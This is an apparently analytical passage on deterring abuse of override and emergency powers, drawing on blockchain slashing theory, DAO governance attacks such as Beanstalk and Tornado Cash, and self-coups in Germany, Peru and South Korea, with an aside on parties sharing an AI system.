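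The most serious abuse is to confirm two blocks that contradict each other. In one block, the attacker sends coins to a currency exchange, which pays him dollars. The other block omits that transfer, so if people later accept it instead, he has both the dollars and the coins. Validators sign their votes, so a validator who supports both blocks leaves two signatures that anyone can check. The software can then confiscate part or all of his deposit, a penalty known as slashing.

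Slashing punishes after the fact, as the review of an override does, but it is much easier to analyse. The offence has an exact definition, two signatures prove it, and the system already holds the money it would confiscate. Researchers can therefore prove what will happen whatever strategy the attackers choose, which nobody could do for a night manager or a president. The proofs cover only what is in the models, which mostly leave out courts, police and reputation.

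### Punishing attackers without ruining everyone

Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, has no deposits. Its participants compete with computing power, and its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued that anyone with most of that power would do better to follow the rules than to attack the system and destroy confidence in their own coins. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) find only weak evidence that such attacks lower the price of the coins. If the price did collapse, honest owners would lose as much as the attacker. A more drastic threat is to change Bitcoin's central calculation, but this would make everyone's specialised machines useless, including those of honest participants.

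A loss that everybody shares is also a poor deterrent. In *STAKESURE*, Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) imagine an outsider who bribes validators to join an attack. He promises to pay slightly more than a validator would normally earn if the attack fails, and almost nothing if it succeeds. A validator who expects the attack to fail should take the bribe because it pays better than honest work. A validator who expects it to succeed should also take the bribe, because the currency will collapse whatever he does. If everyone reasons this way, the attack succeeds and the outsider owes almost nothing. Slashing gives each validator a reason to refuse, because refusing saves his own deposit.

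Budish and colleagues therefore ask for blockchains that are "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse". A blockchain meets this standard if honest validators can always recover everything they put in, and attackers end up with less than they put in after any attack that confirms contradictory records. The definition holds the currency's price fixed, so a general crash doesn't count as punishment.

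An attack counts as "expensive" if the attackers lose anything, however little, regardless of what they gain elsewhere, such as the dollars from the exchange. In terms of the deterrence formula, the standard guarantees that the sanction will take effect, but not that it will be large enough to outweigh the gain.

Punishment afterwards matters because the attack itself may cost little. Suppose all validators together earn 10 an hour. Competition should push their earnings down to roughly the cost of tying up their deposits, so holding those deposits also costs about 10 an hour. Budish and colleagues consider an attacker who needs less than twice the existing total of deposits. A three-hour attack would then cost him under 60, even if the deposits were worth a million, provided he got them back afterwards.

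### Three theorems

Whether anyone can meet the standard depends on two things: whether honest validators stay online, and how late their messages may arrive.

Budish and colleagues study blockchains that must keep running when honest validators go offline without warning. They prove that, even if messages arrive reliably, no such blockchain can meet the standard against attackers who control at least half of the resources. Suppose an honest group and a dishonest group are the same size. The dishonest group works in private, as if the honest group had gone offline, while the honest group carries on in public. When the dishonest group publishes its record, a newcomer cannot tell which group is honest. Any rule that punished the attackers would therefore punish honest validators if the roles were reversed.

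If all honest validators stay online but messages may be delayed for an unknown length of time, the limit falls to one-third in the standard case. The proof divides the validators into three equal groups, one of them dishonest. The dishonest group deals separately with the two honest groups, whose messages to each other are delayed, and helps each confirm a different record. By the time those messages get through, the attackers may have sold everything and left, escaping even the losses from a crash in the currency.

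The positive theorem assumes that honest validators stay online and that message delays have a known limit, even in a crisis. The limit can be days or weeks, long enough for people to contact one another by other means, while normal transactions still take seconds. Under these assumptions, Budish and colleagues construct a proof-of-stake blockchain that meets the standard as long as the attackers control less than two-thirds of the deposits. They designed it to prove this is possible and leave speed to later work.

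In a blockchain with 100 validators who have equal deposits, a block needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means at least 67. Two contradictory blocks need 134 votes between them, so at least 34 validators must have voted for both, which honest validators never do.

| Attackers | Honest votes needed for each block | Can they confirm two contradictory blocks? | Deposits they are sure to lose |
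|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | No, because two blocks would need 74 honest votes and only 70 exist | None |
| 50 | 17 | Yes, if different honest validators see different blocks | At least 34 |
| 70 | 0 | Yes, without any help | None guaranteed |

With 50 attackers, at most 16 of them, about a third, keep their deposits. With 70, the attackers can confirm a second record by themselves and might hide it until they have withdrawn their money. Punishment thus works against a group that is strong enough to do damage but still needs some honest votes.

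The designers could raise the two-thirds limit by requiring more votes to confirm a block. If a block needed 81 votes instead of 67, slashing could work against up to 79 attackers. But any 20 validators could then stop the blockchain by staying silent, just as B and C could block A under a strict consent rule by not answering the phone.

### Proof, timing and agreement

According to Budish and colleagues, this kind of punishment works only if there is proof of who is guilty, the proof reaches honest validators before the attackers cash out, and the honest validators agree on the state of the record after the punishment.

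Each of the failures described above involves at least one of these. Proof is missing where validators may go offline, because the newcomer cannot tell the two groups apart. Where messages may be delayed indefinitely, proof exists but can arrive too late. The blockchain in the positive theorem solves this problem by adding a round of voting to spread evidence promptly and by locking deposits for longer than the evidence takes to arrive. Ethereum also makes validators wait before they can withdraw.

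The attack has left two official records, so even once the culprits are known, a confiscation has no effect until people agree which record it belongs in. The validators who have to agree may still include attackers. Suppose that 56 of the 100 validators attack and 34 of them lose their deposits. The other 22 make up a third of the 66 who remain, and by staying silent they can block any vote that needs more than two-thirds. Budish and colleagues therefore use a slower procedure for recovery, in which one validator after another proposes a new starting record until validators holding a majority of the remaining deposits support one.

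Even this slower method fails if there are too many attackers. If 70 validators attack and 34 are punished, the remaining 36 can outvote the 30 honest validators on what happens next.

Earlier research focused on proving who broke the rules. Several blockchain designs can do this, but few of the papers on them explain how anyone would then carry out the punishment. Even with a perfect log, B and C would still have to agree on what to do and act before A moved its assets.

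Confiscation does not repair the harm either, because systems usually destroy the money they take. This punishes the attacker but leaves the exchange without its dollars. Deb and colleagues propose using the confiscated money to compensate victims who have bought insurance. It could cover losses up to the amount the validators had deposited, but only if someone manages to confiscate the deposits.

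### When the attackers know they will win

Budish and colleagues assume that the attackers have already formed a group and know its strength. In practice, validators who want to attack must first find one another, and the traditional argument for slashing relies on this difficulty. A validator who signs two contradictory blocks to see who will follow has already committed the offence, and he will lose his deposit if nobody joins him.

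In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) challenge this argument. They define a "monopoly threshold" as the smallest share of voting power that lets a group both confirm any two contradictory blocks and decide which transactions enter the record. A confiscation is itself a transaction, so a group above the threshold can keep its own punishment out of the record. In the example with 100 validators, 67 would be enough, the same number at which the guarantee from Budish and colleagues stops holding.

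Their theorem shows that validators can find out whether they have enough support before any of them does anything punishable. If enough are willing, they attack, block the penalties and withdraw their deposits; otherwise they do nothing and lose nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium even though nobody knows at the start how many others will join. No validator could do better by changing plans while the others kept to theirs.

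The size of the deposits does not matter, because the attackers never risk them. In the model, a gain of one dollar each would be enough to motivate the attack, even against the roughly $100 billion that validators have deposited on Ethereum. If the night manager could also learn the outcome in advance, he would attempt a decisive override only when it was certain to succeed (q = 1), so no penalty for failure would affect him. Reviewers are therefore safer if a would-be attacker cannot tell whether they can still stop him.

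Chung and Liu-Zhang sum up the problem as "the enforcer is the defendant". In an ordinary loan, the bank can seize the collateral without the borrower's consent. With slashing, the validators who must approve a confiscation may be the people who stand to lose the money. There is nothing to punish until they have enough power to attack safely, and by then they can block the punishment.

Software cannot easily fill this gap, because leaving a transaction out is much harder to prove than signing two blocks. Deb and colleagues class this kind of censorship as a fault that people have to recognise and resolve by discussion, which takes far longer.

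Chung and Liu-Zhang state most of the theorem's limits themselves. Their model is idealised and needs a larger coalition than it takes to break the rules. It assumes that the attackers' transactions go through on time, charges no fees, and ignores any fall in the currency's price. A real validator might worry that his deposit would be worth less by the time he withdrew it, but this would matter less if he expected the attack to go ahead without him, since he would then suffer the fall anyway.

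The theorem also does not make the attack inevitable. A validator would gain nothing by joining if nobody else did, so universal honesty can be an equilibrium too. The model also allows for honest validators who refuse to join whatever the profit. If 34 of the 100 were honest in this way, the others could never reach 67, so protection against a coordinated attack would come from the number of honest validators rather than the size of their deposits.

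Despite this result, slashing is still useful because it works against smaller groups and penalises carelessness. Chung and Liu-Zhang mention that operators often lose money through mistakes such as running the same validator on two machines.

The theorem covers only penalties that the blockchain itself imposes. Users, a court or some other outside authority can still punish the attackers, which is known as "social" slashing. Chung and Liu-Zhang think this may be the only effective response to such an attack. It is slower and less predictable, but the attackers' votes do not control it.

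### Beanstalk: an emergency rule and borrowed votes

Many projects built on blockchains are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, in which people who own a special token vote on proposals and software carries out the result. Beanstalk, a DAO on Ethereum, issued a currency called Bean that was meant to stay at one dollar. According to Halborn, a blockchain security firm, Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a proposal skip the standard process and take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

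The rule required wide agreement in return for speed, so it was not strictly an override. On 17 April 2022, however, one attacker met that requirement alone. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes how he submitted a proposal and waited the required 24 hours. Then, in a single transaction, he borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain roughly 80% of the votes, approved his proposal, took the protocol's funds and repaid the loan.

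He could do this with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. If any step fails, the software cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender needs no collateral. If the attempt had failed, the attacker would therefore have lost little beyond the fees and his preparation. He also had no deposit that anyone could confiscate, unlike a validator, whose money stays locked up for a time after voting. Someone who votes with borrowed funds may be gone a second later.

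The 24-hour wait, which should have given other voters time to object, applied to the proposal and not to the votes. The security firm Sigma Prime explains that an emergency vote could take effect in the same block as the loan that paid for it. Nobody could see a hostile majority during the wait because it did not exist yet. The code that would move the money was also unavailable for inspection, since the attacker published it only at the end. He had disguised the plan as a donation to Ukraine, and Halborn reports that some of the tokens went to a Ukrainian donation address.

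Reports of the loss differ by more than $100 million because they measure different things. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The larger figure is the total value Beanstalk held, according to The Chain Bulletin's *Beanstalk Farms Loses $182M Following Exploit*. The project's developers counted about $77 million in users' non-Beanstalk assets, close to the attacker's profit (Beanstalk Farms, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit*, 2022).

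That leaves a gap of about $105 million. Much of it was probably Beanstalk's own currency and claims on it, which lost their value when the attack destroyed confidence in them. The Chain Bulletin lists 36 million Beans among the stolen assets. At a dollar each, they would account for about a third of the gap. Beanstalk's users lost more than twice what the attacker gained, so catching him and recovering all of his profit would not have covered their losses.

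The developers had emergency powers of their own. Beanstalk Farms says they shut down voting, paused the system and destroyed the Beans left in the attacker's software. This limited further damage, but the $77 million was already gone. Beanstalk later required several people to approve changes through a shared wallet, restoring something like joint control.

The attacker took the money and disappeared, so he didn't need to disable Beanstalk's voters. He resembles the injurer in accident law whom nobody can find. He would still have faced punishment if the police had identified him.

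### Tornado Cash: control returned by the attacker

The Beanstalk attacker laundered his gains through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' coins to hide where they came from. Just over a year later, someone took over the DAO that ran Tornado Cash.

On 20 May 2023, Tornado Cash's members approved a proposal that looked almost the same as one they had accepted before. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an extra feature that let the proposal's author replace the code after the vote. He used this to give himself 1.2 million votes. The members had about 700,000 between them, according to Haig in *Hackers Steal $1M From Tornado Cash, Then Propose to Fix Governance Takeover*.

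The members had the right to review the code, but few people in DAOs do this carefully. In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues analysed, an average of only 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the security firm CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that outside experts should check every proposal, but admitted that the industry did not do this and that it would be slow and expensive.

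The attacker withdrew 483,000 of the DAO's tokens and exchanged most of them for ether worth about $890,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). He could have done more damage, but votes could not change most of Tornado Cash's software. The exception was one branch holding nearly $1 million, where DL News' *‘Not over yet’: Tornado Cash attack rages on with $1m in jeopardy* reports that a change would have taken seven days, long enough for users to withdraw their money. Both limits protected users without anyone having to outvote the attacker.

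On 21 May, he proposed resetting his own votes to zero. The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. ForkLog reports that it took effect and that the members regained control.

The outcome of the review depended on the attacker's consent. Even if every member had supported the proposal, he could have defeated it by 1.2 million votes to 700,000. He voted for it instead, according to Unchained. While the vote was still open, the technology writer Molly White observed that the DAO had no real choice about whether the proposal passed. The attacker lacked control over only the last step, because any member could put the proposal into effect once it had passed, as Fortune reported.

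Nobody knows why he gave up control. He had already sold most of what he took and may have had no further use for the votes. He may also have wanted to raise the price of the tokens he still held, which rose about 10% on the day he made the offer. The members recovered their authority but not the tokens he had sold, and they did not punish him. Asking an American court for help would also have been awkward, because the US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash the year before.

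This makes Tornado Cash a clearer example than Beanstalk of an attack that disabled the reviewers, at least those inside the system. The case also shows that an attacker may give power back voluntarily, though B and C would be unwise to count on that.

Members of another DAO could not punish an attacker but could bargain with him by threatening to destroy the funds he wanted. In November 2023, someone bought enough votes to take over what remained of Indexed Finance, a project for managing investments. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that its members had proposed, a day earlier, to move the remaining funds to a place where nobody could ever reach them. The attacker did not have a majority in that vote because he had bought his tokens after it began. If the members had gone ahead, he would have gained nothing and they would have lost everything, so the two sides negotiated. He withdrew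 his own proposal and received about $10,000.

### How far the comparison with human reviewers goes

The comparison is most useful for showing that a sanction is worthless if it needs the offender's cooperation, whether in a committee or on a blockchain. Nixon could have Archibald Cox dismissed, but he could not dismiss the Supreme Court or Congress, which had the role that outside users and courts have for a blockchain.

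Parties that share an AI system also need to agree on how to respond to an offender, as blockchain users do. Suppose A uses an override to replace the joint system with an altered version. B wants to restore last week's copy, while C, whose customers already depend on the new one, wants to keep it and fine A. B and C have both seen the log and think A is guilty. But if the agreement requires two votes for any response, A escapes punishment for as long as they disagree.

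The numbers from blockchains do not carry over to other institutions. The two-thirds limit comes from a voting rule and from the assumption that validators can influence the outcome only by voting. A president with a loyal regiment might defeat a unanimous parliament, and a single judge might stop him if the soldiers obeyed her. In the agreement between A, B and C, the emergency exception lets A act alone, so A does not need a coalition.

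Evidence is much simpler on a blockchain, where two signatures prove that a validator broke the rules and his reasons do not matter. No such proof can show that A invented an emergency, because the reviewers have to judge what A's staff knew and whether they believed the emergency was real. Human reviewers will therefore sometimes punish honest people, which the definition used by Budish and colleagues rules out. Blockchains have the same problem when a validator fails to vote, since he may be sabotaging the system or may have lost his internet connection.

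In other respects human reviewers are stronger. Once a validator withdraws his deposit, the blockchain has nothing left to confiscate. A person who leaves office can move his money abroad, but a court can still imprison him. British police arrested Pinochet 25 years after his coup. Human institutions can therefore miss a deadline and still punish an offender, provided they or some other court survive. Because they can imprison him, their maximum penalty is also usually harsher than the loss of any deposit.

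Outside enforcement has also rescued blockchain projects, though not reliably. In October 2022, a trader drained the treasury of Mango Markets, a lending and trading project, by manipulating the price of its token. He then asked the members to vote to give up legal action in return for most of the money. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that the members rejected this proposal but later accepted another, under which he returned part of the money. The members' vote could not bind US prosecutors, who charged him anyway.

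The best-known rescue dates from 2016, when an attacker took about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the record that undid the theft. A minority refused, and their version still exists as Ethereum Classic. The users could reverse the theft without the attacker's permission because everyone had a copy of the record and could choose which version to continue. Citizens facing a self-coup cannot copy their country and continue without the president.

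## Emergency powers used against legislatures and courts

Constitutions grant emergency powers for the same reason that A, B and C agreed to their 72-hour exception. Legislators may be slow, divided or unable to meet when a danger requires immediate action. But a leader who uses these powers usually also commands the army and police, and some leaders have used both against the legislators and judges responsible for reviewing their use of the powers.

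### Locke and Jefferson on acting without permission

The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a ruler needs "prerogative", a power to act for the public good where the law gives no guidance, and sometimes against the law. Legislators cannot foresee every danger and may respond too slowly. In one of Locke's examples, someone pulls down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

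If the people think the ruler has used this power for his own benefit, Locke gives them no judge on earth to appeal to, so their only remedy is to revolt. The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, calls this "a tall order indeed". The threat of revolt is also a poor deterrent to ordinary abuse, since few people would start a revolution over one unlawful arrest.

Thomas Jefferson, who had recently left the American presidency, argued in an 1810 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, that senior officials must sometimes go beyond the law to save the country. He expected constitutional authorities, rather than a revolution, to judge them afterward. An official who breaks the law in this way risks himself on "the justice of the controlling powers of the constitution", and his position makes it his duty to take the risk. Jefferson's own administration had done so after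 a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake* in 1807. It bought military supplies for which Congress had voted no money, then told Congress, which approved.

Jefferson imagined a president who could buy the Floridas cheaply three weeks before Congress was due to meet. He thought the short delay was a powerful reason to wait. But if one congressman was sure to stall the vote until the seller changed its mind, Jefferson thought the president should buy at once and trust Congress to forgive him. The second case is more troubling because the president would be getting around a legislator who was using his right to delay. That is closer to overriding a refusal than to acting when nobody can be asked.

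Colvin's question arose from a real case in New Orleans, where General James Wilkinson had seized men he suspected of conspiring with Aaron Burr, a former vice-president, and sent them away although the law entitled them to a trial there. Wilkinson expected Burr's men to arrive from upriver and a British fleet from the sea, but neither came. Jefferson insisted that reviewers put themselves in the general's position and judge him on the information he had. This standard sensibly guards against hindsight, but reviewers can apply it only if they know what the official knew and wanted. Historians later found in Spanish archives that Wilkinson had been taking money from Spain for years.

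### Breaking the law openly

Gross developed Jefferson's idea into his Extra-Legal Measures model. He rejects two more familiar approaches. The first applies the constitution in full at all times, but he thinks governments will ignore it when the danger is grave. The second gives governments special legal powers for emergencies, but he thinks these powers tend to outlast the danger and spread to other uses. Israel's government, for example, acquired the power to issue emergency regulations in 1948 and at first used it mainly for security, but from 1974 used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters.

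Under Gross's model, the law does not change. He imagines police officers who are certain that their prisoner has planted a bomb in a shopping mall and that only torture will make her reveal where it is. Torture remains illegal without exception. If the officers torture her anyway, they must admit it openly, and the public then decides what to do with them, either directly or through elected representatives. It can demand their resignation or prosecution, or it can ratify the act, for instance through a law that grants them immunity. The victim may still be able to obtain compensation if the public ratifies the act.

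Officials cannot know beforehand whether the public will forgive them, and Gross wants this uncertainty to make them hesitate. It should also deter bad officials more than good ones. Suppose the sanction is 100, and the public would ratify an honest official's act with probability 0.9 and a schemer's with probability 0.2. The honest official expects to lose 10 and the schemer 80, so the schemer needs a much larger gain to go ahead.

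The model works only if the public can still punish the official afterward. If the schemer's act has a 0.9 chance of ending free elections and independent courts, his expected loss falls from 80 to 8, which is less than the honest official's. The threat of punishment then deters the honest official more than the schemer.

Gross's model contains some protection against this. His example of ratification by voters is a president who is re-elected in free and democratic elections where torture was a major issue, which would exclude a vote held under threat. He also notes that torturers may face proceedings in foreign courts, whose judges they cannot dismiss. His more general answer rests on his premise that constitutional arguments have not greatly constrained any government facing an emergency. If he is right, a ruler prepared to abolish elections would also ignore a carefully drafted emergency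 clause, and the objection applies equally to every other approach.

Emergency law can affect the behaviour of people other than the ruler. Soldiers deciding whether to obey and legislators deciding whether to meet also need to know what is legal. If everyone accepts that leaders may sometimes break the law and seek forgiveness later, a soldier has less reason to refuse an illegal order on the first night of an emergency.

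### How often self-coups succeed

Political scientist Arthur Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) defines self-coups as rapid moves by sitting leaders to "overthrow" their own governments and illegitimately keep or extend power. Using eight datasets and his own research, Goldsmith confirmed 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 and excluded another 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. Any count depends heavily on the definition because so many cases are borderline.

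Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses a narrower definition, covering leaders who extend their constitutional terms by extra-constitutional means. Of 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, 64 (77%) succeeded. In ordinary coups, where soldiers or other members of the elite try to remove the leader, about half of roughly 490 attempts since 1950 have succeeded. That figure usually comes from a dataset by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

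Sitting leaders probably have an advantage, because they already command the army and control the government. But the success rate covers only leaders who chose to try. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* makes this point about ordinary coups, which are rare and often succeed because plotters weigh their chances before acting.

Suppose 100 leaders would like to close their legislatures. Eighty of them have a 0.2 chance of success and the other twenty have a 0.8 chance. The prospect of punishment deters anyone whose chance is below 0.64, as in the night manager example when sanctions could not exceed 200. Only twenty leaders try, and about sixteen succeed, a rate of 80%. If all 100 had tried, only about 32 would have succeeded. The eighty who were deterred do not appear in any dataset, because they made no attempt that could be recorded.

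Suppose a reform cuts the chance of success to 0.2 for ten of the twenty stronger leaders. Those ten no longer make an attempt, and about eight of the other ten succeed. The reform has halved the number of successful self-coups without changing the success rate. A rate of 77% therefore doesn't show that punishment fails to deter, and A could not use it to estimate its own chances. The number of attempts among leaders in office is a better guide to deterrence, though it also depends on how many leaders want more power.

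Zhu expected leaders who extended their terms in this way to stay in power longer than those who took power in coups, but found no statistically significant difference after excluding very short tenures. The damage to institutions does seem to last longer than after a coup. Countries' scores on a standard scale of democracy typically fell after an ordinary coup and recovered within two years, but they kept falling over the same period after a leader illegally extended his own term. These are averages, and the countries may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that legislatures and courts can remain weakened well after the leader has lost power.

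### Germany, 1933

Germany's 1919 constitution made the president answer to the Reichstag, the elected parliament, for his use of emergency powers, but it also let him dissolve the Reichstag. Under Article 48, he could take emergency measures to restore public order and suspend certain basic rights. He had to inform the Reichstag immediately and withdraw the measures if it demanded this. In July 1930, the Reichstag voted to cancel President Paul von Hindenburg's emergency decrees. He dissolved it the same day and issued a new decree before the next Reichstag could meet.

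Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag again two days later. No parliament was sitting when an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building on 27 February. The next day, Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which had no expiry date and suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, along with protection from arbitrary arrest. The government blamed the fire on a communist plot and used the decree to arrest communist politicians during an election campaign.

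In the election on 5 March, the Nazis won 288 of the 647 seats and their nationalist allies won 52. Together they had a majority, so the new Reichstag was not going to cancel the decree. They still lacked the two-thirds majority needed for the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution.

The Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933 in an opera house, with Nazi paramilitaries in the building. All 81 communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats were in custody, in hiding or in exile. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, and only Social Democrats opposed it.

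The arrests alone do not explain the result. The 444 votes in favour would have exceeded the two-thirds threshold of 432 even if all 647 deputies had attended and the missing ones had voted no. Hitler also needed the Catholic Centre Party, which had 73 deputies. He made it promises about the churches and the courts, and its members had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

The government used the emergency power, which did not itself abolish parliament's authority, to arrest some reviewers and frighten others. It then obtained a permanent change through something resembling the ordinary procedure. A could do the same by suspending C's representatives and threatening B. If B consented to a new agreement before the 72-hour override expired, the two-party rule would be formally satisfied.

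Germany's courts kept some independence for a while. In December 1933 the supreme court convicted Marinus van der Lubbe of setting the Reichstag fire and acquitted the four communists on trial with him. The government responded by moving treason cases to a new People's Court.

Events the next year showed that ratification means little when the offender controls it. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler had at least 85 people killed, including rivals in his own movement and a former chancellor. On 3 July his cabinet used its new legislative power to pass a one-sentence law declaring the killings legal as an emergency defence of the state. Hitler then openly acknowledged them in a speech to the Reichstag, which by then contained only Nazis and their guests. He had acted outside the law, admitted it and received approval, as Gross's model requires, but no one there could safely have refused.

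Germans did not regain the power to review these acts while the Nazi regime lasted. The Allies took over that role in 1945, after the Second World War. Their tribunal at Nuremberg sentenced Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister who had prepared the Reichstag fire decree, to death for crimes that went far beyond the decree.

### Peru, 1992

On 5 April 1992, Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, announced on television that he was closing both houses of Congress. He had no legal power to do so. Under the 1979 constitution, a president could dissolve the lower house only after it had forced out three cabinets, and could never dissolve the Senate. Fujimori said that Congress and corrupt judges were obstructing his fight against economic collapse and the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency that was killing thousands of people.

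Soldiers occupied Congress and the main courthouse. Within days, Fujimori dismissed thirteen Supreme Court judges and the whole constitutional tribunal. A later decree stopped dismissed judges from challenging their removal in court. When Fujimori closed the Senate, he also ended a Senate committee's investigation into killings in Barrios Altos, a district of Lima, where a military death squad had killed 15 people at a party in November 1991.

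Some members of Congress met elsewhere, declared the presidency vacant and swore in the vice-president. The army ignored them.

Other governments had more influence. The United States suspended aid, and Fujimori held elections for a new congress that November under pressure from the Organization of American States, a regional body of governments. Foreign pressure does not always have this effect. In an illustrative analysis, Goldsmith finds that countries receiving more economic aid after a self-coup tended to be less likely to hold competitive elections.

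Peru is a harder case for Gross's model than Germany because most Peruvians approved of Fujimori's self-coup. Polls put support at about 80%, and voters narrowly accepted a new constitution in 1993 and re-elected him by a large margin in 1995. This might count as ratification, since he had acted in public and the opposition could campaign, but he had also chosen the timing, dismissed the judges who might have ruled against him and taken a large advantage over his rivals. A public that wants quick results can also approve the removal of institutions it will need later. When three judges on a new constitutional tribunal ruled in 1997 that Fujimori could not stand for a third term, his majority in Congress dismissed them.

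Fujimori lost power in 2000, after a video showed his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribing a legislator. He went to Japan and resigned by fax. Japan regarded him as a citizen and would not extradite him, but in 2005 he travelled to Chile, which extradited him to Peru two years later.

Peruvian courts convicted Alberto Fujimori in four cases that were not overturned. In December 2007 he received six years for ordering an illegal search of an apartment. In April 2009 he received 25 years for two kidnappings, the Barrios Altos murders and the killing of ten people from La Cantuta university in July 1992. Later that year he received seven and a half years for paying Montesinos $15 million of public money, and six years for bribery and illegal phone-tapping. The sentences ran concurrently, for a total of 25 years.

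None of these convictions was for the self-coup itself. An extradited person can normally be tried only for the offences that the extraditing country approved, and Chile had approved no charge of rebellion. The conviction most closely tied to the self-coup was for the kidnapping of the journalist Gustavo Gorriti, whom soldiers took from his home within hours of the announcement.

In November 2007 a court convicted several of Fujimori's former ministers of rebellion for supporting the self-coup. Most received suspended sentences, but the former interior minister, Juan Briones, was sentenced to ten years for rebellion and kidnapping. The leader of a self-coup can therefore stay in power for eight years, win elections and still go to prison, along with some of his helpers.

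Fujimori's conviction is more encouraging for justice than for deterrence, because his main sentence came 17 years after the self-coup. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a punishment delayed that long counts about a sixth as much as an immediate one. He also had a fair chance of escaping punishment, and might have done so if he had stayed in Japan. A president pardoned him in 2017, a court cancelled the pardon the next year, and another court restored it. He left prison in December 2023 and died nine months later.

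### South Korea, 2024

South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in a war or a comparable national emergency. Under martial law, he can restrict the press and public meetings and take special measures over the government and courts, but not over the legislature, the National Assembly. He cannot dissolve the Assembly. He must notify it of the declaration, and must end martial law if a majority of all its 300 members demand it.

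President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the Assembly, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. He said he had to root out "anti-state forces". I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, gives the times of the first events that night:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:28 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| Soon after | Legislators and citizens gather at the Assembly, where about 1,900 police block the entrances |
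| 11:25 p.m. | The head of the army becomes martial law commander, and his first decree bans political activity, including the Assembly's |
| Around midnight | More than 200 soldiers enter the Assembly's grounds |
| About 1 a.m. | All 190 legislators present vote to demand an end to martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts it |

The legislators needed 151 votes, and the demand would have failed by one if the police and soldiers had kept out another 40 of them. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told a commander to break down the doors and drag people out.

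The law made clear what the legislators had to do, but they also had to reach the chamber to vote. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, credits the vote's success to the citizens who rushed to the building, the hesitation of the troops, the opposition members who climbed the walls, and support from members of Yoon's own party. Staff also delayed the soldiers with furniture barricades. The vote might well have failed if any one of these had been missing.

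The events still count against Gross's premise that law hardly constrains a government in an emergency. Yoon sent troops against the Assembly despite the constitution, but once it voted to lift martial law, he could no longer claim a legal basis for keeping them there, and his cabinet agreed to lift it within hours. In Peru, where the army firmly supported the president, a vote by the legislators had no effect.

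The memory of earlier prosecutions may also have helped. Chun Doo-hwan, a general who seized power after a mutiny in 1979, went to prison in the 1990s along with other officers. Prosecutors had at first declined to charge him, arguing that a successful coup creates a new legal order. Legislators passed a special law to allow the trial, and the supreme court rejected the prosecutors' reasoning. Korean officers in 2024 therefore knew that obeying an unlawful order could send them to prison years later, though nobody can measure how much this influenced them.

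### Removing and trying Yoon

Yoon was still in office and in command of the army after martial law ended. A first attempt to impeach him, which needed 200 votes, failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away. A second passed a week later by 204 votes to 85, with the support of 12 members of his party, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*.

The Constitutional Court had the final decision on Yoon's removal, but three of its nine seats were vacant. Removal takes six votes, so any one of the six sitting judges could have restored him to power by voting against it. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, who had become acting president, refused to fill the vacancies until the parties agreed on the candidates. The Assembly impeached Han too, and his replacement appointed two judges. The vacancies were a less visible threat to the review than the soldiers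 had been, but they might have had the same effect.

The Court ruled that even a high-level political decision is open to judicial review, according to a translation by the news service Korea Pro. That ruling rejects an argument Yoon's defenders could make, that judging an emergency is a political matter for the president. On 4 April 2025, all eight judges voted to remove Yoon.

He also tried to resist the criminal investigation. When investigators came to arrest him in January 2025, his security service blocked them with barricades. They succeeded later that month, and a court's decision to extend his detention led supporters to storm the courthouse. By 4 December 2026, the three main prosecutions had reached these stages:

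| Charge | First verdict | Appeal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the cabinet and resisting arrest | 5 years | 7 years | Final since 9 July 2026 |
| Leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment, February 2026 | Verdict due on 26 January 2027 | Prosecutors again want the death penalty |
| Sending drones to North Korea to justify martial law | 30 years | 23 years | Appeal court ruled on 4 December 2026 |

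The case that is now final involved attacks on both the record and the reviewers. Yoon had to consult his cabinet before declaring martial law, but he called in only some ministers, and several of them testified that he simply told them his decision. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that the courts found he falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed it. He was also charged with ordering an army commander to delete records from secure phones, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*. Gross would excuse an official only after he gave an honest account of what he had done. Yoon declared martial law in public but concealed how he had done it, and he has always maintained that it was lawful.

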